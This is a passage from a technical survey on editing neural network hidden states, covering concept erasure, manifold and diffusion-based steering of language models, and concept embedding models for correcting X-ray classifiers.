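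In a test on short biographies, erasing gender from BERT's final hidden states reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited states brought the gap back up to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. Removing a concept's linear traces therefore doesn't ensure that a later classifier will treat the groups equally.

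Accounting for correlations made a large difference when the researchers erased parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", at every layer of several language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, a similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The scores below are the average number of bits the models needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better:

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
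|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Prediction from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Both methods remove the same linear information, so the gap between them suggests that SAL causes avoidable damage. Part-of-speech information helps predict text, so some of the loss under LEACE is unavoidable. But the edited Pythia model and two of the other three Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. Even the smallest possible change at each layer can therefore add up to severe damage across a whole network.

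*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee of equal group averages doesn't rule out a linear score that usually ranks people from one group above those from another. If one group has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and everyone in the other has 0, both averages are 0, yet a random member of the first group ranks above a member of the second only a third of the time. LEACE may also remove information that a task needs, because it removes everything that the concept predicts linearly. A variant called SPLINCE limits this loss by preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task's labels, but it makes a larger edit.

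A doctor usually wants to change a finding rather than erase it. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) adapt LEACE for this by subtracting twice as much, which reverses the concept's correlation with the states instead of removing it. In the example, (2, 1.8) becomes (−2, −1.8). They prove that this is the smallest change of its kind. A common form of steering reflects a state across the plane perpendicular to the mean difference. It is the special case of this method in which the coordinates have equal variance and no correlations.

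The reversal swaps "present" and "absent" for every input, so it suits a concept that splits all the data into two groups. MidSteer relaxes this requirement and allows one-way changes between two concepts that needn't cover all the data. In Gaintseva and colleagues' experiments with language models and image generators, both methods switched concepts more reliably than ordinary steering.

### Following a curve

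Every method above that relies on Σ treats the ordinary states as a single ellipsoid. When the states for a concept lie on a curve, as with the days of the week, these methods can favour the empty space in the middle. Wurgaft and colleagues (May 2026) propose manifold steering, which moves states along a curve fitted to real ones.

The weekday curve is a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through the average hidden state for each of the seven days after the states are reduced to 64 principal components. Steering from Tuesday to Friday means replacing the model's state with successive points along this curve.

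They describe this as a choice of cost, but one that varies from place to place:

M(h) = I ÷ (α × density at h + β)

Here α and β are positive constants. Distances under M are shorter where ordinary states are common and longer where they are rare. The shortest route between two states is always a straight line if M is constant, but it can bend if M varies. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, the density is 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, α is 9 and β is 1. The straight line from Tuesday to Friday has an ordinary length of 1.95 and a length under M of about 1.95. The route around the circle has an ordinary length of 2.69, but each unit counts as 0.32 under M, so the total is 0.85.

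The main test was whether the model's predictions along a route resembled its normal ones. Wurgaft and colleagues tried every pair of start and end values, with 50 points along each route, and measured how far the predictions strayed from a curve fitted to the model's unedited predictions. Lower scores are better:

| Concept | Curved route | Straight route |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
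| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved routes, probability moved smoothly through neighbouring values, such as from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a smooth sequence of normal predictions and then searching for hidden states that would produce it. These states matched the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, scoring 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that for these concepts, realistic hidden states and normal outputs go together. But the search could use only the first 32 of the 64 components used to fit the curve, which excluded many other possible solutions in advance.

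In one of two more complex tests, a language model read long sequences of words that followed a random walk on a five-by-five grid, and the researchers fitted a curved surface to its states. Steering along the surface could change the model's vertical or horizontal position on the grid while leaving the other almost unchanged. Straight-line steering made the position jump between the start and the end. In the other test, a network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering produced blurred or ambiguous cars at intermediate positions, while steering along a curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

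The grid test gives some evidence about collateral change, but only in the other coordinate of the same surface. Because the method replaces the state with a point computed from averages, these experiments don't show whether other details of the prompt would be preserved. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to the original state could preserve more of them, but the result might not lie on the curve.

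Both routes in these tests also end at the same average state, so following the curve makes no difference to a correction that goes all the way to the new value. Fitting the curve requires knowing how the values are arranged, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy for future work. A finding labelled only as present or absent, such as edema, gives just two averages, and the smoothest curve through them is a straight line. Severity labels would provide more points and could show whether the states follow a curve.

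## Can a generative model make edited states realistic again?

A generative model can learn the distribution of activations from recorded states, whatever shape those states form, without labels for a concept's values. It can then move an edited state towards regions where real states are common, so the edit can be crude.

### Early versions in image classifiers

Researchers denoised hidden states in image classifiers years before anyone used the idea for steering. *Fortified Networks* (2018) and Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, insert a denoising autoencoder into a network's hidden layers. During training, they add random noise to ordinary hidden states, and the autoencoder learns to recover the originals. If the noise has a small variance σ², a well-trained autoencoder's correction is roughly

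(output − input) ÷ σ² ≈ gradient of log p(input)

where p is the density of ordinary states. The correction therefore points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Far from the ordinary states it may point the wrong way, because training rarely produces examples there. Larger noise during training helps with this, but it also blurs the distribution that the autoencoder learns.

A large reconstruction error is itself a warning sign. Lamb and colleagues let a small language model continue from its own output instead of from real text. The autoencoder's error was 3% higher than on real text after 50 characters and 34% higher after 300.

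They also worried that denoising could merge states that should stay distinct. A network that decides whether a sequence has more ones than zeros must keep an exact count, and neighbouring counts may have very similar states. In their test, denoising never made this network worse, but it didn't help on long new sequences.

These networks learned to use denoised states during training. Editing a finished network is harder because its later layers are fixed, so the repair has to produce states that those layers already handle well.

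### Adding noise and removing it

Luo and colleagues built such a repair for two Llama language models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their generative model, trained on states from the language model's middle layer, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Each training example mixes a real state z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

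At t = 0, z_t is the real state z₀, and at t = 1 it is pure noise ε. The diffusion model receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the state to the noise. It generates an artificial state by starting from pure noise and taking small steps opposite to the predicted direction.

A repair starts from the edited state instead:

1. Edit the state, then standardise each coordinate using the mean and spread of real states.
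2. Mix the result with fresh noise up to t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation and pass the state to the next layer.

We can calculate the effect of t exactly for an ideal diffusion model of the earlier two-coordinate example, where the correlation is 0.9 and the surgical edit gives (2, 0). Along a principal component with variance s², the repair multiplies the displacement, on average, by

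(1 − t)s ÷ √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

and adds some random variation from the noise. The results for different values of t are:

| Noise level t | Average repaired state | Random spread per coordinate | Average squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | (2, 0) | 0 | 21.1 |
| 0.2 | (1.77, 0.20) | 0.22 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | (1.11, 0.51) | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | (0.40, 0.25) | 0.95 | 2.1 |

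Real states have an average squared distance of 2, so a larger t makes the state more realistic. But it also removes more of the edit and replaces more of the original state with random, plausible detail. At t = 1, the output would be an ordinary state with no connection to the input.

The repair shrinks displacements much more along low-variance directions. At t = 0.5, it keeps 99.5% of a displacement along a component with variance 100, but only 10% along one with variance 0.01. This removes strange combinations, but it also shrinks any genuine detail that the network encodes along a low-variance direction.

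### How realistic are the generated states?

As one check, Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances, between 50,000 states generated by a diffusion model and as many real ones. For the 8-billion-parameter language model, the distance was 5.93. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder scored 6.91, even though they started from real states and the diffusion model started from noise. Both scores are well above the 2.60 between two sets of real states. The fit was closer in the smaller Llama model, where the largest diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for the autoencoder and 0.22 for real states.

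In plots of the first two principal components, artificial states looked like real ones after about 20 steps. This is weak evidence, because the autoencoder's reconstructions looked just as real in such a plot.

In a check more relevant to editing, Luo and colleagues took unedited states from 2,048 text passages, added noise up to t = 0.5, removed it in 20 steps and put the results back into the 8-billion-parameter model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. These are perplexity increases of about 5% and 22%. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, whose states were not used to train either method, the loss rose by 0.086 and 0.222 respectively.

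The repair therefore preserves most of what the model needs to predict the next word. It is less destructive here than in the two-coordinate example, probably because real states have thousands of correlated coordinates, so the diffusion model can infer much of what the noise hides. An average over web text could still miss the loss of details that rarely affect the next word.

### Steering with the repair

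Luo and colleagues tested the repair on three kinds of steering. To steer sentiment, they added a mean-difference vector to make the model continue neutral opening phrases in a positive tone. They also steered along 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder, and along vectors for three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up). In each case they varied the steering strength and scored the text for the target concept and fluency.

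In all three tests, the model expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency when the edited states were repaired. The benefit was clearest for strong edits, in which the steering vector was at least as long as the average state. After one such edit, the model continued a sentence about government plans with a string of zeros without the repair, and with text about a new railway line when the repair was applied.

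Larger diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better repairs. For the smaller Llama model, the training loss followed

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52 halves with each 60-fold increase in C, and the sentiment scores improved along with the loss. But the largest of these diffusion models had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model it repaired, and each repair runs it about 20 times per token.

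Fluent text can still fail to answer the question. Luo and colleagues asked a model what to do on a trip to Okinawa while steering it towards a feature for changes in data. Without the repair, the model recommended a bridge and kept mentioning the bridge's measurements. With the repair, it discussed temperatures and gave no recommendations, which expressed the feature better but ignored the question. Wu and colleagues' steering test, described earlier, also scores relevance to the instruction, but Luo and colleagues' comparison does not.

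### Does the repair undo the edit?

Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the text expressed the concept, but not how much of the original shift survived in the hidden state. Their paired examples suggest that the repair removes some of the shift, or at least allows a stronger edit. To reach the same fluency, they used a strength of 2 for the evil persona without the repair and 3 with it. For sentiment, they used 1.2 without it and 1.6 with it.

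A partial loss needn't be a problem if a stronger edit can make up for it. In the two-coordinate example, repairing an edit to (3.6, 0) at t = 0.5 gives (2, 0.91) on average. A then has its intended value of 2, and this average state has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.9, compared with 4.6 for the surgical edit.

The main independent test used ESM-2, a protein language model that predicts missing amino acids much as BERT predicts missing words. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained the same kind of diffusion model on ESM-2's hidden states. They steered three properties up and down, then compared the resulting proteins with and without repairing the states at t = 0.7. At a moderate strength, the difference in hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water) between steering up and steering down was 0.08 points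 without the repair and 1.58 with it. At the highest strength, the difference was 1.40 without the repair and 3.38 with it.

So the repair made these edits more effective, which it couldn't have done just by shrinking them. Perhaps much of the raw shift had little effect on the later layers, and the repair turned it into a combination of values to which they normally respond. Hinjos and Urcelay didn't test this explanation.

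The repair worked less well for edits towards beta strands, a rarer structure that hardly occurred in the unsteered proteins. It lowered the share of each chain that formed strands at four of the five edit strengths tested. At the highest strength, the share was 11% without the repair and 6% with it.

### Pulling unusual states towards common ones

A repair can also change a state that needs no repair. Hinjos and Urcelay ran their procedure without steering, so it only masked and replaced amino acids over 30 rounds. Without the repair, hydrophobicity moved towards the middle, rising by 0.35 in proteins that started low and falling by 0.28 in those that started high. With the repair, it rose in both groups, by 1.15 and 0.54. The bias due to the repair was 1.77 times the standard deviation among natural proteins. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that moving states towards high density pushes them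 towards the composition that is typical under the diffusion model.

The same bias can make an edit look successful. In another test, the repair alone raised the share of helix from 54% to 77%, while the strongest edit towards helix reached 72% without the repair. Anyone testing a repair should therefore also run it without an edit and subtract the effect of the repair alone.

In the two-coordinate example, a repair at t = 0.5 moves even the realistic state (2, 1.8) to (1.57, 1.51) on average. This is a serious concern for medical images, because a patient with a rare disease may have a correct hidden state far from those of most patients, and the repair could make that patient look more typical. Luo and colleagues didn't test rare states separately.

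Scoring repaired states with the same diffusion model that repaired them can also make the repair look better than it is. Hinjos and Urcelay found that the strongest steering raised the diffusion model's loss on hidden states from 0.869 to 1.743, and that one repair brought it back to 0.944. But when they ran the completed proteins through ESM-2 again, the new states were no more typical with the repair than without it. The proteins were also less likely to fold properly, with or without the repair, which Hinjos and Urcelay attribute to how much of each protein the procedure rewrote. A classifier wouldn't have this last problem, because it never has to turn an edited state back into an input.

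### What happens to the other concepts?

Luo and colleagues scored only the target concept and fluency, so their results don't show whether the repair reverses collateral changes. There is reason to doubt that it does so reliably, because the diffusion model receives the edited state but not the original. It can replace a strange value with a likely one, but it can't determine what the value was before the edit. In the two-coordinate example, the edit left B at 0, but the repair raised it to 0.51. This increase is a new collateral change on the surgical reading and an incomplete propagation on the evidence reading.

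Luo and colleagues suggest giving the diffusion model the clean state as an additional input, which could reduce this loss. A good test would be to measure the map of 67 behaviours described earlier with and without the repair, at edit strengths that produce the target equally well, and see how many side effects remain.

The diffusion model also treats every token separately. Suppose a story is about a woman called Anna, and an edit makes the state at her name resemble the state for a man's name. That state may be normal on its own, in which case the repair would probably change it little, even though it contradicts the rest of the story. Adding independent noise at each token could also make previously consistent states slightly inconsistent.

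A model that accounts for context might catch such errors. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained models to predict the distribution of a language model's hidden states over its answer, using only the states from the prompt. With 500,000 training prompts, the predictions also worked on new kinds of prompts, although they overestimated the answers' variance by 30% to 96%. The models predict the average state over a whole answer, so they couldn't repair the state at an individual token, but they could show that an edited answer is unusual for its prompt. He and Jiralerspong suggest using these predictions for interventions but haven't yet done so.

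### Editing inside the generative model

Several recent methods use the generative model itself to make the edit, so the edited state doesn't need a separate repair. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Luo's that also receives a written description, such as "Be helpful". To edit a state, they run the model backwards with a description of the current behaviour, which takes the state part of the way towards noise. They then run it forwards with a description of the wanted behaviour. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far back they go.

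This procedure adds no random noise. If both descriptions were the same, it would return the original state apart from numerical error, whereas Luo's repair changes the state even when there is no edit. But if the states with and without a concept follow normal distributions with the same covariance, an ideal version of the method at λ = 1 adds exactly the mean difference, like ordinary steering. It can improve on a full-strength steering vector only where the two groups of states have different or more complicated shapes.

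Shi and colleagues tested persona steering in three language models, and the method produced the wanted traits most strongly in all three. However, they averaged only over answers with a coherence score above 40, so this result doesn't show how often an edit made the text incoherent.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also uses a written description, but learns to move each state directly to its steered version. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) trains an autoencoder to learn the surface that states lie on, then steers along that surface without labels for the order of the values. *MANCE* makes a case for such global models because one model could serve many edits, while *MANCE*'s local estimate must be recomputed for each state.

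None of this guarantees that other concepts stay the same. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a theorem that does, under strict conditions. It uses an autoencoder whose encoder removes the concept from the state and whose decoder receives the concept's value separately. To edit a state, one encodes it and decodes it with a new value. If the reconstruction is perfect and the encoded state is independent of the concept, only the concept changes. (The theorem also requires that no relabelling of the remaining factors leaves their distribution unchanged.)

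In the theorem, changing "only the concept" means leaving whatever is independent of the concept unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, the encoder could keep B − 0.9A, which is independent of A if the states follow a normal distribution. Encoding (0, 0) and decoding it with A = 2 then gives (2, 1.8), so B still moves with A, as on the evidence reading. Real autoencoders meet the theorem's conditions only approximately.

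A learned score for hidden states doesn't have to measure realism at all. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) trains a network to give low "energy" to states that lead to wanted answers and high energy to states that lead a model to refuse harmless requests. It then moves each state downhill:

new state = h − η × gradient of the energy at h

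where η sets the step size. This pulls states away from false refusals, but a state with low energy could still be one that the model never normally produces.

For image networks, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, translate hidden states into separate factors that people can understand. The translation is reversible, so it loses no information by itself, and a user can change one factor and translate the result back. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) turns the edited representation into a picture and feeds it back into the classifier. The classifier then computes its hidden state from an actual input, so the state is one that an input can produce. The picture may still be unlike any the classifier saw in training, and the generator may have changed more than the user intended.

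## Do learned concept embeddings keep corrections in distribution?

Generative repair fixes a hidden state after an edit has disturbed it. Another approach is to train the network so that a correction produces a state its later layers have learned to use. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a correction overwrites one number. The models in this section replace that number with a vector, called a concept embedding, and learn one version for "present" and another for "absent". A correction switches between the two, so nobody has to search for an edited state or choose the size of the edit.

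### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced this design. For each input and each concept, the network computes a vector c⁺ for "present" and a vector c⁻ for "absent", often with 16 numbers each. A small scoring layer reads both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The network then mixes them:

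c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

A final layer predicts the answer from the mixtures for all the concepts, placed end to end.

Suppose edema has c⁺ = (1, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.3) for one X-ray, and the model gives edema a probability of 0.1. The mixture is (−0.8, 0.32). If a doctor reports edema, p becomes 1 and the final layer receives (1, 0.5). Both c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the image, so the corrected vector can still carry information that no listed concept covers, such as heart size. In an ordinary bottleneck, the correction would erase any such leaked information.

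The final layer must also be trained on corrected states. During training, each p has a 0.25 probability of being replaced by the concept's true value, so the final layer receives a mixture of corrected and predicted concepts, as it will in use.

On photographs of birds and faces, this practice made random corrections much more effective. It didn't help the other kinds of bottleneck that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried. One of these, a hybrid bottleneck, has unlabelled numbers beside its concept scores. Corrections barely changed its accuracy, probably because the final layer could rely on those numbers instead. Concept embeddings also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did, perhaps because even the wrong vector carries information about the answer.

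A correction changes only the edited concept's part of the state, which fits the surgical reading. Unlike the covariance-based bottlenecks, it doesn't update related concepts, so "edema present, lung opacity absent" can remain an out-of-distribution pair even though each vector is in distribution on its own. Switching from c⁻ to c⁺ can also cause collateral change. If c⁻ encodes heart size and c⁺ doesn't, confirming edema removes that information.

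### Practising a series of corrections

Random practice penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or ten. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argue that the model therefore has no incentive to do better with more help. In their version, each training step starts with about a quarter of the concepts corrected, then corrects up to six more, one at a time. The loss for the answer combines the errors before and after these T extra corrections:

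(error before + γᵀ × error after) ÷ (1 + γᵀ)

With γ = 1.1 and six corrections, an error afterwards counts 1.77 times as much as one before.

The network also learns which concept's true value to request next. During training, it imitates a policy that has access to the correct answer and always picks the concept whose true value would most increase that answer's probability.

Without corrections, the new version was about one percentage point less accurate than the 2022 model on birds and more accurate on faces. With corrections, it outperformed every other model in the comparison. After many corrections in random order, it did better than the 2022 model with corrections in the order chosen by the all-knowing adviser. The advantage therefore comes partly from how the network uses corrections, not just from choosing the right concepts to correct.

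Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in this version than in ordinary bottlenecks or the 2022 model. They suggest leakage can be healthy here, because the leaked information survives a correction and can still improve the answer. But they warn that a model trained to follow corrections will follow malicious ones more readily.

### When the input itself is unusual

Information that survives a correction can also do harm. Suppose an X-ray is noisy, but a doctor can still read it and corrects all 13 findings. The network computed every c⁺ and c⁻ from the noisy image, so the corrected state still consists of vectors affected by the noise. The input-specific information in these vectors normally helps, but the noise has made it abnormal. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) call this leakage poisoning.

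They tested this by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which set up to 10% of the colour values in test images to their minimum or maximum. In plots of the 2022 model's states for bird photographs, the noisy and normal images formed separate groups even after every concept was set to its true value. The plots used t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so accuracy is better evidence.

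The effect on accuracy is clearest in a comparison of two other models, an ordinary bottleneck and a post hoc bottleneck with a residual path. The residual path is an extra connection that carries unlabelled information from the hidden state to the answer.

| Bird concepts corrected | Ordinary, normal images | Ordinary, noisy images | Residual path, normal images | Residual path, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
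| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Once the user has corrected every concept, the ordinary bottleneck's answer depends only on the corrected values, so the noise has no effect. In a model with a residual path, that path still carries information from the noisy image, and accuracy stays 38 points lower than on normal images.

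Embeddings can keep corrections in distribution if all inputs share them. The probabilistic bottleneck that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023 draws sample vectors for each concept to represent the model's uncertainty. A correction replaces these samples with a learned average for "present" or "absent", which is the same for every input.

Two patients with the same 13 corrected findings receive exactly the same state, whatever else their X-rays show. This drawback matters most when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on animal photographs with only 9 of the usual 85 attributes. On normal images without corrections, the probabilistic model identified 67.1% of the animals, compared with 90.1% for the 2022 embeddings.

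### Limiting what each input can add

Two models from 2025 are designed to keep the useful input-specific information without letting it spoil corrections. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) learns a shared centre for each value of a concept. The network still computes an embedding from each input, but a training penalty pulls it towards the centre for the concept's correct value. This penalty includes half the squared distance between the embedding's mean and that centre. A correction then replaces the embedding with the centre. Almudévar and colleagues use a similar penalty against leakage.

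V-CEM behaves like the 2022 model with no penalty and more like an ordinary bottleneck with a large one. On normal inputs, it was at least as accurate as the 2022 model on four of five datasets and half a point lower on the fifth, a set of restaurant reviews. On noisy inputs, corrections were about as effective in V-CEM as in ordinary bottlenecks but had little effect in the 2022 model. De Santis and colleagues tested only random noise. A corrected concept keeps nothing from the input, so correcting every concept still discards any input information that the concept list omits.

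MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, keeps some input-specific information after a correction. Each embedding is the sum of a shared vector s and an input-specific vector r(x), which the model scales down when it is unsure of the concept:

c⁺ = s⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x)

The formula for c⁻ has the same form, and the model mixes the two vectors as before. H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

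H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The scaling factor is 0 when the model is certain about a concept and 1 when the predicted probability p is 0.5. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions tend to be less certain on unusual inputs. A correction changes p in the mixture but not the scaling factor, which still depends on the model's original prediction.

To see what this does, suppose the shared vector for "edema present" is (1, 0). The input-specific part is (0, 0.4) for a normal X-ray and (0, −5) for a noisy one. After a doctor confirms edema, the final layer receives:

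| Image and original prediction | Input-specific embedding | Shared embedding | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, p = 0.95 | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.29) |
| Noisy, p = 0.6 | (1, −5) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.15) |
| Noisy, p = 0.05 | (1, −5) | (1, 0) | (1, −3.57) |

MixCEM removes nearly all of the abnormal part in the second row, but most of it remains in the third, where the model is confident and wrong. This is a serious weakness because confident mistakes are the kind a doctor needs to correct. To reduce it, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adjust the predicted probabilities after training so that they better match how often the model is right. The adjustment uses ordinary validation images, so it can't guarantee that the model will be suitably uncertain about unusual ones.

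As a further safeguard, the training loss includes a term for predicting the answer from the shared vectors alone, with every concept set to its true value. The network also randomly drops input-specific vectors during training, so the final layer learns to work without them. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 random choices of which vectors to drop.

The extra loss term seems to matter more than the random dropping. In tests on a reduced set of bird photographs, giving this term a low weight made corrections less effective on both normal and noisy images. The rate of dropping made little difference unless the model dropped every input-specific vector. Corrections still worked well when training didn't reward accurate concept predictions. However, dropping helped on noisy photographs of faces, a harder task.

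### What a corrected model should achieve

To judge whether an unusual input spoils a correction, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. For any kind of test input and any set S of corrected concepts, it requires

accuracy after correcting S ≥ average probability of the right answer given only the values of S

The average is over the real data. If a doctor's corrections alone give the right answer 80% of the time, a model that also sees a noisy X-ray should do at least as well, since it could ignore the image.

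The ideal model for the right-hand side is a Bayes classifier, which gives the exact probability of each answer given the corrected values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate it with a small neural network that receives the concept values but not the image. During training, they hide each value with probability 0.25 so that the network learns to handle missing values. But with nine concepts, only about one training example in 10,000 has at most one value visible. The network may therefore do poorly when the user has corrected very few concepts, which would make the standard too easy to meet at the start of the curve.

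They corrected concepts in random order on six tasks, including the animals with 9 attributes and the birds with 22 of their usual 112 concepts. On noisy animal photographs with the nine-attribute list, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the 2022 embeddings and up to about 41 points more accurate than the 2023 version. Even with all nine attributes corrected, its accuracy fell from 98.0% on normal photographs to 83.7% on noisy ones.

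These gains came with little loss of accuracy on normal images, where MixCEM without corrections was at most about two points less accurate than the best concept-based model on any task. It was still far from robust without corrections, identifying only 16.7% of the noisy animals.

Among the models that cope well with incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images. When all the listed concepts had their true values, it beat the approximate Bayes classifier on the animal images with the short concept list and on the face images. It could do this only by using information from the noisy images, so some of the leaked information was still useful.

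MixCEM fell below the standard on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and briefly on the faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels, since CLIP produced the CIFAR-10 labels and some face labels, such as "attractive", are subjective. This may explain why the concepts were hard to predict, but the CIFAR-10 labels were still informative about the answer, since an ordinary bottleneck reached 89.3% on the noisy images with every concept corrected. The training settings may also have contributed, because tuning gave the shared-vector loss a tenth of its usual weight on CIFAR-10, and low weights had weakened corrections in the bird tests.

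When the researchers reduced test images to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the two earlier embedding models with all corrections made. In another test, they trained models to add handwritten digits, then replaced the digits with photographs of house numbers for testing. With every listed digit corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than that of the 2022 model, but only 3 points higher than that of the probabilistic model with shared embeddings. Most of the gain over the 2022 model in that test may therefore come from the shared embeddings.

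Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues more broadly for keeping some leakage. He says real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. In his view, leakage can be benign if training also rewards right answers when every concept has its true value, as MixCEM's extra loss term does. Critics object that users can then no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that the scores can't fully explain the answer in any model with an incomplete list. That is true, but in a bottleneck without leakage, users at least know that nothing outside the list affected the answer. He accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections when the inputs change.

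### What this requires of a finished network

Unlike Laguna's edits, concept embeddings need new layers to compute the vectors, a new final layer that takes them as input, and concept labels for the training data. MixCEM's experiments started from pretrained image networks but kept training their weights. On the bird photographs, MixCEM took 50 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 30 for the 2022 model and 54 for the 2023 version. Once trained, it ran only about 4% slower than the 2022 model.

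De Santis and colleagues come closer to adding embeddings to a finished network. They froze a pretrained image network and a pretrained language model, then trained V-CEM on the features these produced. A hospital could likewise avoid much of the training by keeping the early layers of its X-ray classifier and replacing the later layers with new ones that give the answer. The result could suit a doctor who wants accurate predictions after a correction. But a researcher couldn't use it to learn how the original classifier uses edema, and a regulator might treat it as a new model.

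Keeping the original network doesn't prevent leakage poisoning. Laguna's search stays close to the patient's own hidden state, so most of the noise in that state will probably remain after the edit. Adding a steering vector also leaves the rest of an unusual state unchanged. Bounded intervenability can help detect this problem without retraining the original network. One would add noise to labelled X-rays, edit their hidden states to the true concept values, and compare the classifier's accuracy with that of a small model that sees only those values. If the small model does better, using the image has made the corrected prediction worse.
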